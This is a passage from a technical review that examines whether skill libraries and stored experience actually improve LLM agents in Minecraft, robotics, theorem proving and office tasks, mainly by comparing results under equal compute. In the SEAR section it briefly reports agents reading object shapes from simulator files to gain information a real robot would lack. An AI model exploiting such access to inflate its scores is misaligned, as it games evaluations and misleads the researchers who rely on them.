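In a separate test, Wang and colleagues let the agent play for 60 minutes instead of 20. Its success rate at making a diamond pickaxe rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. They present the rising curves as a sign that JARVIS-1 "is constantly improving its skills".

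But an agent that learns nothing will also succeed more often if it has more time. Suppose its chance of success were the same in every 20-minute stretch. Over three stretches it would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0622)^3 \approx 17.5\%,$$

which is higher than the 12.5% they observed. The appendix gives the same 6.22% for a limit of 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes of play, not 20. In that case an hour contains two stretches, and the expected rate is about 12.1%, almost exactly the observed one. The calculation is crude, since an agent halfway through a game already has some tools and may also be stuck somewhere. Even so, the results show no sign that the agent gets better as the game goes on.

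The memory is also an unlikely cause because the agent had completed its four epochs before this test began. The harness stores only plans that have succeeded, so a game adds little to the memory while the agent is still looking for its first diamonds.

The comparison with VPT, a model that learned from videos of people playing and then from 1.4 million episodes of trial and error, points to replanning instead. VPT's success rate barely moved in the longer game, from 2.5% to 3%. When a pickaxe wore out, VPT tended to use the wrong tools or craft things it didn't need. JARVIS-1 made a new plan and a new pickaxe. That is a real advantage, but an agent with no memory of earlier games could have it too. (The paper's headline claim of being five times as reliable seems to divide JARVIS-1's 60-minute result by VPT's 20-minute one. With 60 minutes each, the ratio is about four.)

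In one part of this experiment, Wang and colleagues filled three memories for four epochs each, using tasks chosen by GPT, by people or at random. The agent whose tasks GPT had chosen did best in the 60-minute test and finished soonest. All three memories were filled over the same number of epochs, so the choice and order of practice tasks seem to affect how useful the memory becomes.

### An episode compared with a program

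Whereas a Voyager program runs the same code each time, JARVIS-1's planner uses a stored episode to write a new plan, which the controller then carries out. This lets the agent adapt to its situation. If it already has a furnace, the planner can leave out the steps for making one, but a Voyager program can skip them only if its code checks for one. Both planning and control can go wrong, however, and a stored episode about finding diamonds doesn't make the controller any better at digging.

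JARVIS-1 stores each episode with its context, so it can also prioritize episodes from places that look like its current surroundings. Voyager's descriptions of its programs may not include where the programs worked.

On the other hand, one episode can't call another. Every plan for an iron tool repeats the steps for logs, planks and a crafting table, so plans get longer as the tasks get harder. Episodes combine only when the planner reads several of them and works out how they fit together, and it has to do this again for each task. Corrections don't spread either. When JARVIS-1 learned to save a log as fuel for the shears, its older plans for other iron items stayed as they were. If those items had been made by programs that all called one smelting program, a single correction would have fixed every one of them. (A single mistake would also have broken every one.)

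In *Steve-Evolving*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise JARVIS-1 for leaving its experience in this raw form and discarding its failures. They argue that an agent that keeps adding cases is just searching a bigger archive. Their Minecraft agent turns successful episodes into skills with explicit preconditions and a test for success, and repeated failures into rules about what to avoid. They report that its success rate rose with experience, while agents that only accumulated cases showed no such trend. That conflicts with the gains Wang and colleagues found as JARVIS-1's memory grew. The difference may come from the tasks, since a store of old plans should help most when the agent has already practised the same tasks.

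In *Experience Transfer for Multimodal LLM Agents in Minecraft Game*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that agents like JARVIS-1 consult their memory only for the task at hand. Their agent, Echo, also searches its memory for patterns that suggest new tasks. For example, after smelting iron ore into ingots, it might try smelting gold ore. Echo unlocked items 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as earlier agents.

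Li and colleagues also ran Voyager and JARVIS-1 from scratch on the same twelve sets of tasks, and JARVIS-1 had the higher success rate on all of them. For an iron pickaxe, it reached 85% by the longer of their two limits, compared with 57.5% for Voyager. When Li and colleagues switched off the step in which JARVIS-1 checks its own plans but left its memory unchanged, its success rate fell to 70%, which removed more than half of its lead. The comparison therefore doesn't show that storing episodes works better than storing programs.

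## Do stored skills cause later success?

An agent's success rate can rise while its library grows even if the library does nothing. The agent may just have had more tries, or practised on the tasks that it later faced in the test. To find out whether stored experience helps, researchers have to run the same agent with and without it and keep everything else equal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, did this for agents that write programs to control robots. (The first author is a different Wang from those of the Voyager and JARVIS-1 papers.)

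Their agents work much as Voyager does, writing and revising a program until their time on a task ends. Useful code then goes into a library as skills, along with written notes, and the next task starts with that library.

### Other reasons for a rising success rate

Wang and colleagues list five things that can look like learning from stored experience, and they use a control for each.

- More attempts. As in JARVIS-1's longer games, extra tries can raise the success rate of an agent that learns nothing. The researchers therefore compare one long session with the best of three short ones that take the same total time, and they run each agent with and without a library.
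- Familiar tasks. An agent may do well only from the starting positions it has practised. The final scores come from positions it has never seen, and further tests use changed scenes, new tasks and a new simulator.
- Privileged information. A simulator holds the exact position of every object, which a real robot would have to work out. A separate judge grades each finished program, using starting positions and grading code that the agent can't reach.
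- Luck. Two runs of the same model with the same settings ended 20.9 points apart. The researchers repeat most runs three times, and each repetition builds its own library from nothing.
- A larger budget. Every comparison gives both sides the same development time.

Success on familiar tasks can be misleading, as the experiments with physical robots show. The agents had to reset the scene themselves between practice attempts. Six practice runs reached ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded on all ten test scenes that a person had set up. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block onto an outline. Only 10 of Claude Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

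The controls aren't perfect. Agents found ways to get information that a real robot wouldn't have, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files. Agents without a library could do this too, so it probably inflated the scores more than the difference between agents with and without a library.

A simple check for such problems is to look at the results while the library is still empty. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) studied agents that operate ordinary computer programs. On one group of tasks, the version with a growing library was already well ahead before it had stored any skills. The skills can't have caused that lead, so the paper doesn't credit them with all of the later gains.

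### Separating the library from the long session

The SEAR experiments used seven language models, 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. They tested five of the models in simulation and three on physical robots, with Opus 5 in both groups. The simulated tasks range from lifting a cube to the 105 tasks in cluttered scenes that make up RoboLab. Agents had one hour per task, or two hours per RoboLab task. Each finished program then ran ten times without input from the model, and the score is the percentage of runs that succeeded. The physical experiments had no matching runs without a library, so all the evidence about the library's effect comes from simulation.

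Wang and colleagues compare three conditions. In "Vanilla", the agent gets one full session per task and always starts with an empty library. "Lineage" is the same except that the agent inherits the library from all its earlier tasks and adds to it. In "best-of-3" (BO3), the agent makes three fresh attempts without a library, each a third as long, and the researchers keep the program that did best on a separate set of validation runs. The advantage of Lineage over best-of-3 then splits into two parts:

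$$\underbrace{\text{Lineage} - \text{BO3}}_{\text{total margin}} = \underbrace{(\text{Vanilla} - \text{BO3})}_{\text{one long session}} + \underbrace{(\text{Lineage} - \text{Vanilla})}_{\text{inherited library}}$$

The equation always holds because the two Vanilla terms cancel. It is useful because it separates the library's contribution from that of the long session. On LIBERO-RIG, a set of 18 tasks in which the robot has a hidden hardware fault, Opus 5 scored 97.0% with its library, 96.7% in one long session with no library, and 30.6% with best-of-3. The long session therefore accounts for 66.1 points of the 66.4-point margin between the library and best-of-3, and the library accounts for 0.3.

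On RoboLab, the results were more varied:

| Model | Best-of-3 | Vanilla | Lineage | Effect of long session | Effect of library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% | +4.8 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Kimi-k3 | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% | +23.7 | +21.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% | −2.8 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 14.8% | 23.1% | 30.7% | +8.3 | +4.1 |

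(DeepSeek-v4-flash ran with a library on only the first 58 tasks because its provider retired the model. Its Vanilla score on those tasks was 26.6%, which gives the gain of 4.1 points.)

Whether a long session helps depends on how soon the model first succeeds. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.6-flash typically had their first success within 40 minutes, the length of one short attempt, and did slightly better with three short attempts than with one long session. The other three models typically needed about an hour or more. Kimi-k3 submitted a program in only 10% of its short attempts but 68% of its long ones, so much of its 23.7-point gain from long sessions may come from having time to finish.

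### Where a library helps most

Wang and colleagues grouped 25 pairs, each combining one of five models with one of five groups of tasks, by the model's score without a library. They then averaged the gain from the library (Lineage minus Vanilla) within each range. The library added 0.9 points where the model already scored above 80%, 12.0 points where it scored between 30% and 80%, and 3.0 points where it scored below 30%.

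The gain at the top is small because a model that scores 95% alone can gain at most five points. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found the same ceiling in a different setting, comparing an agent's behaviour with and without skills on 49 tasks. On the 37 tasks where the agent already passed at least 90% of the checks, skills lowered the pass rate by only 0.5 points, although the agent's behaviour changed a great deal. A library can still save time when it can't raise the score. On LIBERO-RIG, Opus 5 had reached 96% on the validation runs after 30 minutes with its library, and 75% without it.

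A weak model has plenty of room to improve, but it rarely succeeds, so it has few working programs to save, and it often doesn't use the ones it has. DeepSeek-v4-flash imported code from its library in only 20% of its RoboLab programs, and Gemini-3.6-flash called most of its skills just once. Inkling-small, a still weaker model, did so badly that the researchers withdrew it. After 47 tasks, its three libraries contained 0, 6 and 2 skills.

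If the supply of good skills grows in proportion to the success rate $p$, and the room for improvement is $1 - p$, the gain should be roughly proportional to $p(1 - p)$, which is largest at 50%. This model is crude, but the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to their 25 pairs peaks close by, at 43%.

The evidence is much better for the top group than for the bottom group. The average gain below 30% comes from only two pairs, both on RoboLab. Kimi-k3 scored 30.1% on RoboLab without a library, so it only just falls in the middle group, and it gained 21.8 points with one. If the boundary were at 31%, the average gain in the bottom group would be about 9 points instead of 3. The middle group's average also depends somewhat on one extreme result, a gain of 46.6 points for Gemini-3.6-flash on LIBERO-RIG, which comes from two runs that differed widely. Without that result, the average would be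 about 9.5 points.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models whose harnesses changed with experience, and also found that gains varied with model strength. On a benchmark of software repairs, the mid-range Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Qwen3-32B opened the stored material in about 25% of cases, compared with about 96% for strong models. Weak models also stopped following the instructions sooner as a task went on, so they may do badly even with a good library.

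Wang and colleagues also checked how much of the gain a simple rerun would produce. They took 276 cases in which a model had failed a task completely in two runs without a library. On a third run, it had some success in 32.5% of comparisons with a library and 22.5% without one. Luck can therefore account for about two thirds of the successes with a library, and the library for the remaining 10 percentage points. On tasks with some earlier success, the library made an improvement 7.6 points more likely and a decline 8.8 points less likely. These differences are modest, but they come from 1,510 combinations of model and task, while Voyager's comparison with and without its library used only a handful of runs.

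### The same model with a different library

GPT-5.6-sol is the clearest exception to the pattern. It scored 46.9% on RoboLab with no library, well inside the range where libraries usually help, but 42.4% with a library it had written itself. When Wang and colleagues gave it libraries written by other models, it scored 60.6% with Opus 5's and 55.7% with Kimi-k3's.

The model, tasks and time limit were the same throughout. For each task, GPT-5.6-sol received Kimi-k3's library as it stood before Kimi-k3 had attempted that task, so it wasn't copying a finished solution. The difference must come from the libraries' contents. GPT-5.6-sol had mostly saved recipes for locating particular objects, with few checks on whether the gripper was holding anything. In the failures the researchers inspected, it reused distances and thresholds from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they failed in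 a new scene. Kimi-k3's library contained more general routines, such as using the gripper's measured opening to control a grasp.

One weakness of this result is that the researchers used a single library from each of the other two models, and the paper doesn't explain how they selected it. If they picked good ones, the 60.6% overstates the result a typical Opus 5 library would produce. Still, an 18-point gap between two libraries is hard to dismiss when GPT-5.6-sol's three runs with its own library varied by less than a point.

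This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that changing which model wrote the updates to an agent's harness changed the average gains by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. Updates from a 9-billion-parameter model helped about as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6. The likely reason is that every writer in their study worked from records of the same agents solving the tasks. In SEAR, the other models had done the tasks themselves, so their libraries included things that GPT-5.6-sol had never found out. A wide range of models may be able to write up useful experience easily but have more difficulty gaining it.

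A library's value can change over time. During the first seven steps of the RoboLab sequence, Kimi-k3 did 26 points worse with its library than without it, but from step 28 onwards it did 24 to 35 points better. At the start, the library already held material from 207 tasks in a different simulator. A plausible explanation is that this material hindered Kimi-k3 until it had saved routines that suited RoboLab. However, the tasks also changed along the way, and the size of the early loss is uncertain because it comes from only seven tasks.

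Stored mistakes can do lasting damage too. In one experiment, agents practised without a judge and had to work out for themselves whether they had succeeded. One Opus 5 agent wrote a program to check whether an object was in place, and tested it on sixteen attempts. Three of these were failures, and in all three the object happened not to have moved. The checker reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. Since the agent stopped trying whenever the checker reported success, 637 attempts ended without another grasp. The agent saved the checker's verdict as a fact, and every later session inherited it. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. In this case, the stored experience almost certainly made later results worse.

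### What carries over, and how much gets used

The skills that carried over from one simulator to another were general ones. Opus 5 moved from tasks in the MuJoCo simulator to RoboLab, which runs on a different simulator with different commands. About half of its programs in the first half of RoboLab imported a skill from the earlier tasks, and all 86 of these imports came from 12 skills. For Kimi-k3, 42% of programs imported at least one of 14 earlier skills. GPT-5.6-sol made three such imports, and the other two models made none.

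Most of these skills control how the arm moves or grasps. One came from a task where the bowl was too wide for the gripper, so Opus 5 pinched the rim. Later, 66 programs imported that skill. Complete solutions to particular tasks didn't carry over to other tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether general routines help in new places. They had one Opus 5 agent explore RoboLab scenes without knowing the test tasks and write a single program to handle any instruction. They saved four versions of the program during exploration and tested each, unchanged, on the same 44 tasks. Success rose from 15.5% to 31.6% overall, and from 5.8% to 22.5% in twelve scenes the agent had never explored. By the end, the program succeeded 52% of the time on unexplored tasks that needed only routines that had already worked elsewhere, but 1% of the time when a task needed a routine that had never worked,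 such as taking an object out of a container. This is good evidence that accumulated code can make an agent more capable, although it comes from only one agent.

Agents' final programs did not directly use most of the code the agents had saved. Opus 5's RoboLab libraries each held 306 to 322 skills, and a typical final program imported five. Within a lineage (one agent's sequence of tasks with its growing library), the final programs together imported 16% to 21% of the skill modules. The most-used tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses.

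The import counts suggest that most entries in code libraries go unused. They are better evidence for this than the paper's sentence "Most of what a library holds is never used", which opens a paragraph about a different kind of library. Those libraries belong to agents that train a second neural network to control the robot, and they consist of a few procedures and a very long file of notes about training.

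Import counts are an imperfect measure of how much agents use a library. Newer versions had replaced between 96 and 133 skills per lineage, so some of the unused code is old drafts. An agent can also learn from a stored note without importing anything. Between 83% and 93% of Opus 5's programs contained names that appeared in its inherited notes but not in the matching programs it wrote without a library.

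The models differ widely in what they save and what they do with it:

- Opus 5 saves the most, at five to ten entries per task. Its notes often include a reason, such as why it's better to measure something than to assume it.
- GPT-5.6-sol writes helper programs named after particular tasks. Programs that import its most popular skill succeed less often than those that don't.
- DeepSeek-v4-flash never reuses 51% to 71% of its skills, the highest share of any model. Yet its library raised its score on LIBERO-PRO, a set of 160 household tasks, by 18 points.
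- Gemini-3.6-flash writes very short programs and calls most of its skills once.

DeepSeek-v4-flash's gain is hard to explain. The model imported library code in only 34% of its LIBERO-PRO programs, and the programs that copied most from its notes scored lower than those that copied nothing (75% compared with 87%). The model may have copied more on harder tasks, or the notes may have helped in ways that don't appear in the code. The reuse rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a library helps.

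### One skill, a whole library, and the procedure that builds it

Asking whether stored skills help can mean asking what happens when an agent loads a particular skill at a particular moment, what a finished library does for an agent, or what an agent gains from the whole procedure of collecting skills, including the order of its tasks and the rule for admitting skills to the library. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate skills and tools, Zhang (2026) argues that studies often mix up these questions.

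The effect of a single skill is hard to measure. In one RoboLab task, Kimi-k3 had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library, its gripper came down on top of the banana and all ten test runs failed. With the library, its program called a skill from an earlier task that finds the banana's long axis and pinches across it, and all ten runs succeeded. The skill very likely made the difference. But Kimi-k3 also had the rest of the library and wrote a new program, so proving this would require another test with only that skill removed.

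Wang and colleagues report the lift of individual skills, which is the success rate of programs that import a skill minus that of programs that don't. Most of the skills that Opus 5 and Kimi-k3 used at least three times have positive lift, and the ones that transferred between simulators have a lift of 17 to 36 points. This is only a correlation, because the agent decides when to import a skill and may do so more often on easier tasks.

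*Skill Following* (2026), which tested 17 models on coding and mathematics, shows that comparing tasks where a model looked up a skill with tasks where it didn't can be misleading. According to Zhang, it found that a model could do better on the tasks where it looked up a skill, yet do worse on those same tasks than it did with no access to skills. It did better on the tasks with lookups because they were easier.

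Comparing the same tasks with and without skills doesn't completely solve this. In Zhang's example, a skill has no effect, and every attempt at a task has a 50% chance of success. The agent happens to look up the skill only in attempts that are going to succeed. If a researcher compares only those attempts with separate attempts made without the skill, the success rates are 100% and 50%, so the useless skill seems to double the success rate. SEAR's library gain avoids this problem because it averages over all tasks, whether or not the agent used anything from its library.

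Skills that help individually can also be less useful, or even harmful, when combined. *SkillsBench* (2026) gave agents a few curated skills chosen for each task, which raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 18 or 19 points on tasks with up to three skills, but 10 points on tasks with four or more. Zhang describes a follow-up in which other researchers put only skills that had each helped into a library of 202, and the success rate fell by 21 points.

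The effect of a skill library depends largely on how the agent retrieves skills from it. *EconSkills* (2026) tested agents that look up economic data on live websites, using a library of 50 skills. The agents completed 28.1% of tasks without skills and 28.3% with the five most relevant ones. The rate fell to 24.4% with five random skills and to 11.4% with all 50 in the prompt. The five relevant skills seemed to help a little on the kinds of task they came from (48.0%, compared with 44.0% without skills), but the agents did slightly worse on other tasks.

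The procedure matters separately, because it determines what ends up in the library. *Selm* (2026) describes a system that adds, revises and removes skills for working with spreadsheets. Adding five skills to the original five left its accuracy unchanged at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added two more and marked down four that had received bad feedback, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Because both changes happened at once, the result doesn't show how much the marking down contributed.

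SEAR's Lineage condition measures the effect of having an agent collect its own skills, while the experiment with borrowed libraries measures the effect of a finished library. These effects were opposite for GPT-5.6-sol, which lost 4.5 points by collecting its own skills and gained 13.7 by using Opus 5's. It could evidently make good use of a library on RoboLab but didn't build a good one itself.

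### Would the same resources do more elsewhere?

Building a library also takes time. SEAR's equation compares equal amounts of time on the current task and leaves out the time spent on earlier ones. By the time an agent reached RoboLab with its library, it had worked through 207 tasks, with up to an hour for each. That time also produced programs for those tasks, but someone who wanted only the RoboLab programs would have to count it.

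Repeating runs without a library can also improve results substantially. When Wang and colleagues did three full-length RoboLab runs without a library and kept the one with the best validation score, it scored 15 points higher than a single run. The average gain from a library on RoboLab was about 6 points. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the repeated runs used three times the resources, but it shows that libraries need to be compared with simpler ways of using the same resources.

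*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) tested three web-agent systems that save workflows, code or lessons as they work, against a plain agent that saves nothing. The three systems could take up to 10 steps per task, and the plain agent up to 15. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent succeeded on 44.8% of tasks and the others on 39.3% to 41.0%. The plain agent also used fewer tokens, because the other systems use tokens to write and retrieve stored material and to reread it at every step. It had the highest average success rate with two other models as well.

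The plain agent did slightly better than all three systems even without the extra steps. Hajimiri and colleagues also ran it with 10 steps, and its results average about 41.4% over the same tasks, so the stored material gave no overall benefit with this model. On one website, a discussion forum, saved workflows beat the plain agent at 10 steps by about two points, but the plain agent caught up at 15 steps.

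These tasks are mostly self-contained, so an agent has little reason to remember one when it does the next. RoboLab's tasks repeatedly require the same grasps, so a grasp that took an hour to get right is worth saving. Hajimiri and colleagues expect stored experience to help more where tasks are more alike or depend on information from earlier ones. Zhang adds that an unequal budget doesn't invalidate a comparison. Someone deciding whether to switch on a library needs to know how it performs with the budget it actually uses, while someone with a fixed budget needs to know what else that budget could achieve. SEAR gave both sides equal time but not equal computation, so its results can't fully show what else a fixed budget could achieve.

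## How much of a growing library is used again?

Suppose an agent has saved 100 programs and then does 20 new tasks, each of which calls the program for making a furnace and nothing else in the library. The reuse rate is 1% if it means the share of stored skills that later tasks call, and 100% if it means the share of later tasks that call a stored skill. Wang and colleagues use the first kind of measure when they find that SEAR's final programs import 16% to 21% of the stored skill modules. Such a figure can make a library look little used even if the agent relies on its best skills all the time.

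Another option is to measure how often the agent, when it needs a procedure, takes one from the library instead of writing a new one. If the agent in the example also wrote one new program per task, this reuse rate would be 50%.

### What counts as using a skill

The strictest test of reuse is whether a later solution calls the stored code or contains an exact copy of it. A looser test checks only for the skill's name, which allows for small edits. An even looser test counts adaptation, where the model uses a stored skill as an example and writes something similar. Some studies only check whether the agent opened the skill, though it may then have ignored it.

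The task a skill came from also matters. An agent may write a helper, store it, and retrieve it while working on one problem. This divides the problem into parts but carries nothing over to the next one. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, therefore count a skill as reused $n$ times only if it appears in $n+1$ solutions.

When an agent repeats the same tasks, it can retrieve skills far more often than it reuses them on different tasks. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, an agent worked through the same 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP 35 times. It retrieved a stored skill in 82.4% of attempts, but only 43.3% of retrievals were of a skill learned from a different task. The rest were of skills learned from earlier attempts at the same task.

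### LEGO-Prover's 20,000 lemmas

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined two systems reported to do better at mathematics because of a growing library. One was LEGO-Prover, which turns written proofs of competition problems into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its library consists of lemmas, small proved statements that larger proofs can build on. One component, the prover, retrieves lemmas and writes proofs. Another, the evolver, proves lemmas the prover requests and rewrites old ones to make them more useful.

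LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas in four runs. Its developers released logs of the final, successful attempt at each problem it solved, 495 in all. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6%, were given to the prover in those attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. If lemmas are matched by name instead of exact text, six were reused.

The 6% probably underestimates how many lemmas the prover received, because the logs leave out failed attempts. Counting lemmas by name, however, overstates reuse. In one example, the prompt contained a lemma called `algebra_1_generalized`, which stated that $a^2 + 2ab + b^2 = (a+b)^2$, but the finished proof used that name for a different lemma, about the product $(a-b)(a+c)$.

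Neither count includes adaptation, which LEGO-Prover's developers had said was how many of its lemmas helped. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this with a measure of how much of a lemma $\ell$ survives in a proof $p$:

$$d(\ell, p) = \frac{\text{fewest deletions and replacements needed for } \ell \text{ to appear in } p}{\text{number of words and symbols in } \ell}$$

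Insertions don't count toward $d$ because a lemma makes up only part of a proof. The value ranges from $d = 0$ for an exact copy to $d = 1$ for a lemma that shares nothing with the proof. Formal proofs tend to look alike, so a fairly low $d$ doesn't show that the model adapted anything. The researchers therefore compared lemmas the prover had received with others from the same library that it hadn't.

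The lemmas the model had received resembled its proofs more closely than other lemmas did, so the model was adapting them. But this difference disappeared when the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled at least two proofs. Exact matches were also rarely repeated. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 solutions contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and 47 contained a lemma's name. No lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and only one was named in two, as part of a faulty step that an automatic repair program had replaced.

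The prover requests lemmas to suit the problem it is working on, which may be why they were rarely useful for other problems. The 1,233 lemmas average about 2.5 per solution, so LEGO-Prover's rate of library use could still be close to 100% under a looser measure that counted every task with a stored lemma in its prompt.

### TroVE's fifteen functions

The second system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions and saves helper functions in a library. For each question, a model writes five programs without the library, five that create a new helper, and five that import a saved one. TroVE then selects the most common answer among the fifteen programs.

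Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE on 3,201 competition problems from MATH. Its final libraries held only 15 functions, and correct solutions reused two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for primes twice. That is 13% of the functions, not far below the range in SEAR. But three reuses is only about one per thousand problems, whereas a typical Opus 5 program in SEAR imported five skills.

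(The count ignores import statements, which TroVE also saves. A model can easily write `import math` without having seen it in a library.)

### What happens without reuse

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2024) prevented reuse in TroVE by dropping the five programs that import a function. They had the model write more of the other two kinds to keep the total at fifteen. Accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It also rose on two of the other three subjects tested and fell slightly on geometry.

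When each problem was given its own library, LEGO-Prover solved one problem fewer out of twelve. This is weaker evidence, because the budget allowed only two runs and a lemma has few chances to recur among twelve problems.

TroVE's reported gains on MATH seem to have come from extra computation. Its developers reported 20% accuracy, compared with 12% for the same model without a library. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the plain model fifteen tries per question, the same number as TroVE, and it reached 24%. They also found that TroVE's code picked a winner from each group of five programs and then chose among the three winners, which was not the method its developers had described. A single vote among all fifteen programs raised TroVE's accuracy in their reruns from 22% to 25%, but its one-point lead over the plain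 model was not statistically significant.

The voting error may also explain why removing reuse appeared to help. If the experiment without reuse ran on the same code, it had two groups of seven or eight programs, and voting is more reliable within a larger group. With the error fixed, the full TroVE scored 30% on number theory, about the same as the version without reuse, so the library probably neither helped nor hurt there.

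LEGO-Prover's advantage over a simpler method, Draft-Sketch-Prove, disappeared in the same way. Draft-Sketch-Prove asks a model to turn the written proof directly into a formal one. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation, or fourteen times with the reasoning model o3-mini. On a fifth of the test problems, with GPT-4o and 50 attempts each, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler method 23.1%. When they cut LEGO-Prover to nine attempts, which used about as much computation as 50 of the simpler ones, it solved 23.8%. Because a library might become useful only after many attempts, they also gave the simpler method enough extra attempts to match the computation of LEGO-Prover's full run. LEGO-Prover still had no clear lead.

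These experiments show that two systems barely reused their libraries and didn't need to, but the 2024 paper says explicitly that they don't show language models can't reuse what they store. After looking through MATH by hand, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its questions were too varied, and that standard Python libraries already covered what they had in common. For example, a model has little use for a stored function that tests for primes if it can import one.

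### Tasks designed to share skills

*ContinualSkillBench*, from Guan and colleagues, gives agents more to reuse. It has five streams of 100 tasks, in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The researchers put easier tasks first and, among tasks of similar difficulty, started with those a language model judged most likely to teach skills useful for later ones. In an early finance task, the agent has to find a company's cash holdings for two years. In a later one it has to calculate a growth rate, and near the end it has to write a program that calculates the company's cost of capital.

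To check that the tasks overlapped, Guan and colleagues had another model list the core skills that each one required. How often these recurred depended on the rule for deciding that two skills were the same:

| Matching rule | Tasks needing a core skill that an earlier task also needed |
|---|---|
| Same name | 59.6% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 63.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85 | 69.5% |
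| Embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 79.4% |

Embeddings can overstate how similar two skills are in function. They gave `json_file_reading` and `jsonl_file_reading` a similarity of 0.93, but a language model asked whether the two skills do the same job scored them at 0.30, because the file formats need different handling. Still, most tasks had something to reuse under every rule in the table.

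Agents generally did better when they worked through a stream of tasks in order, keeping their context, feedback and skills, than when they started each task afresh. To find out how much of the improvement came from the skills, the researchers added a condition in which agents kept the context and feedback but couldn't write skills. They ran it with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.469 for isolated tasks, 0.585 with context and feedback, and 0.582 with a skill library as well.

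On average, the library added nothing to what the agents gained from remembering earlier tasks. These averages leave out tasks where an agent failed to produce a valid answer, but including them leads to the same conclusion (0.465, 0.569 and 0.568). The result covers only two models and three streams. The library was also compared with a fairly complete record of the same experience, which may not fit in the prompt over thousands of tasks.

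The type of task made some difference. Agents with a library did better in five of six comparisons on questions that require an exact answer, and tied in the sixth. On tasks graded by running a test program, they did at least as well in five of six. On open-ended answers graded against a list of criteria, they did worse in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that written skills help agents follow a fixed procedure or format, but tie them too closely to old solutions when a task is open-ended. The scores fit this explanation, although some of the differences are tiny. For example, the exact-answer scores in finance were 0.364 and 0.455, which would correspond to four and five correct answers out of eleven.

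The two models built very different libraries. GPT-4o wrote 384 skills over the five streams, including 97 for the 100 mathematics tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and called them more often. One of GPT-4o's skills is a short function that selects data between two dates, which a model could rewrite in seconds. One of GPT-5.3-Codex's skills is a guide to working out which figure a financial question asks for, with checks on units and the order of years. Guan and colleagues chose these examples, so they may not be typical, but an automatic grader also rated GPT-5.3-Codex's skills higher on average.

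GPT-4o used the skills less than the other model but still gained almost as much from working in sequence, 0.077 compared with 0.098. If the skills had produced most of the improvement, GPT-4o's gain should have been smaller.

### Libraries that agents use constantly

The skills in *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are specialised agents. A lead agent divides a task, such as fixing a software bug, into smaller jobs. For each job, it either retrieves a specialist from the library or creates one. A specialist consists of a role description, a set of tools, a stopping condition and a way to check the result. A new specialist enters the library only if it has succeeded and differs enough from those already there.

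Across 50 tasks, between 78.8% and 86.4% of the specialists that LAGO used came from the library, depending on the lead model. In a separate run of 150 tasks, the lead agent retrieved a specialist 276 times and created one 51 times, a retrieval rate of 84.4%. The library started with 123 specialists from other tasks, fell to about 80 when the system merged near-duplicates, and finished at 86.

These rates are shares of occasions, not of specialists in the library, so one specialist that runs tests could have supplied all 276 retrievals without changing the rate. The rate also depends on how the lead agent divides its work, because splitting each bug into more routine jobs creates more occasions to retrieve a specialist. The model with the 86.4% rate retrieved 3.94 specialists per task, compared with 1.78 for the one with the 78.8% rate. Starting with a stocked library also raises the rate,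 since LAGO could reuse specialists from the first task onwards.

Wu and colleagues point out that their rate measures retrieval, not whether the retrieved content helps. They tested that separately on 50 tasks. The full system solved 30, a version that shuffled the retrieved specialists' content solved 28, and a version without a library solved 24. This order is consistent with the library helping, but the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, or seven tasks. Lead models with higher reuse rates didn't consistently get better results either. On a harder set of software tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the lowest reuse rate, solved 50%, while the model with the highest rate solved 40%.

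In *SKILLFLOW*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between use and benefit in a larger comparison. They built 166 office-type tasks in 20 families. Each family has eight or nine tasks that follow the same workflow with different content, and the agent starts each family with an empty library. The use rate below is the share of tasks in which the agent read or called at least one stored skill.

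| Model | Skills per family | Use rate | Change in tasks completed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.05 | 45.8% | +8.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.50 | 32.5% | +6.6 |
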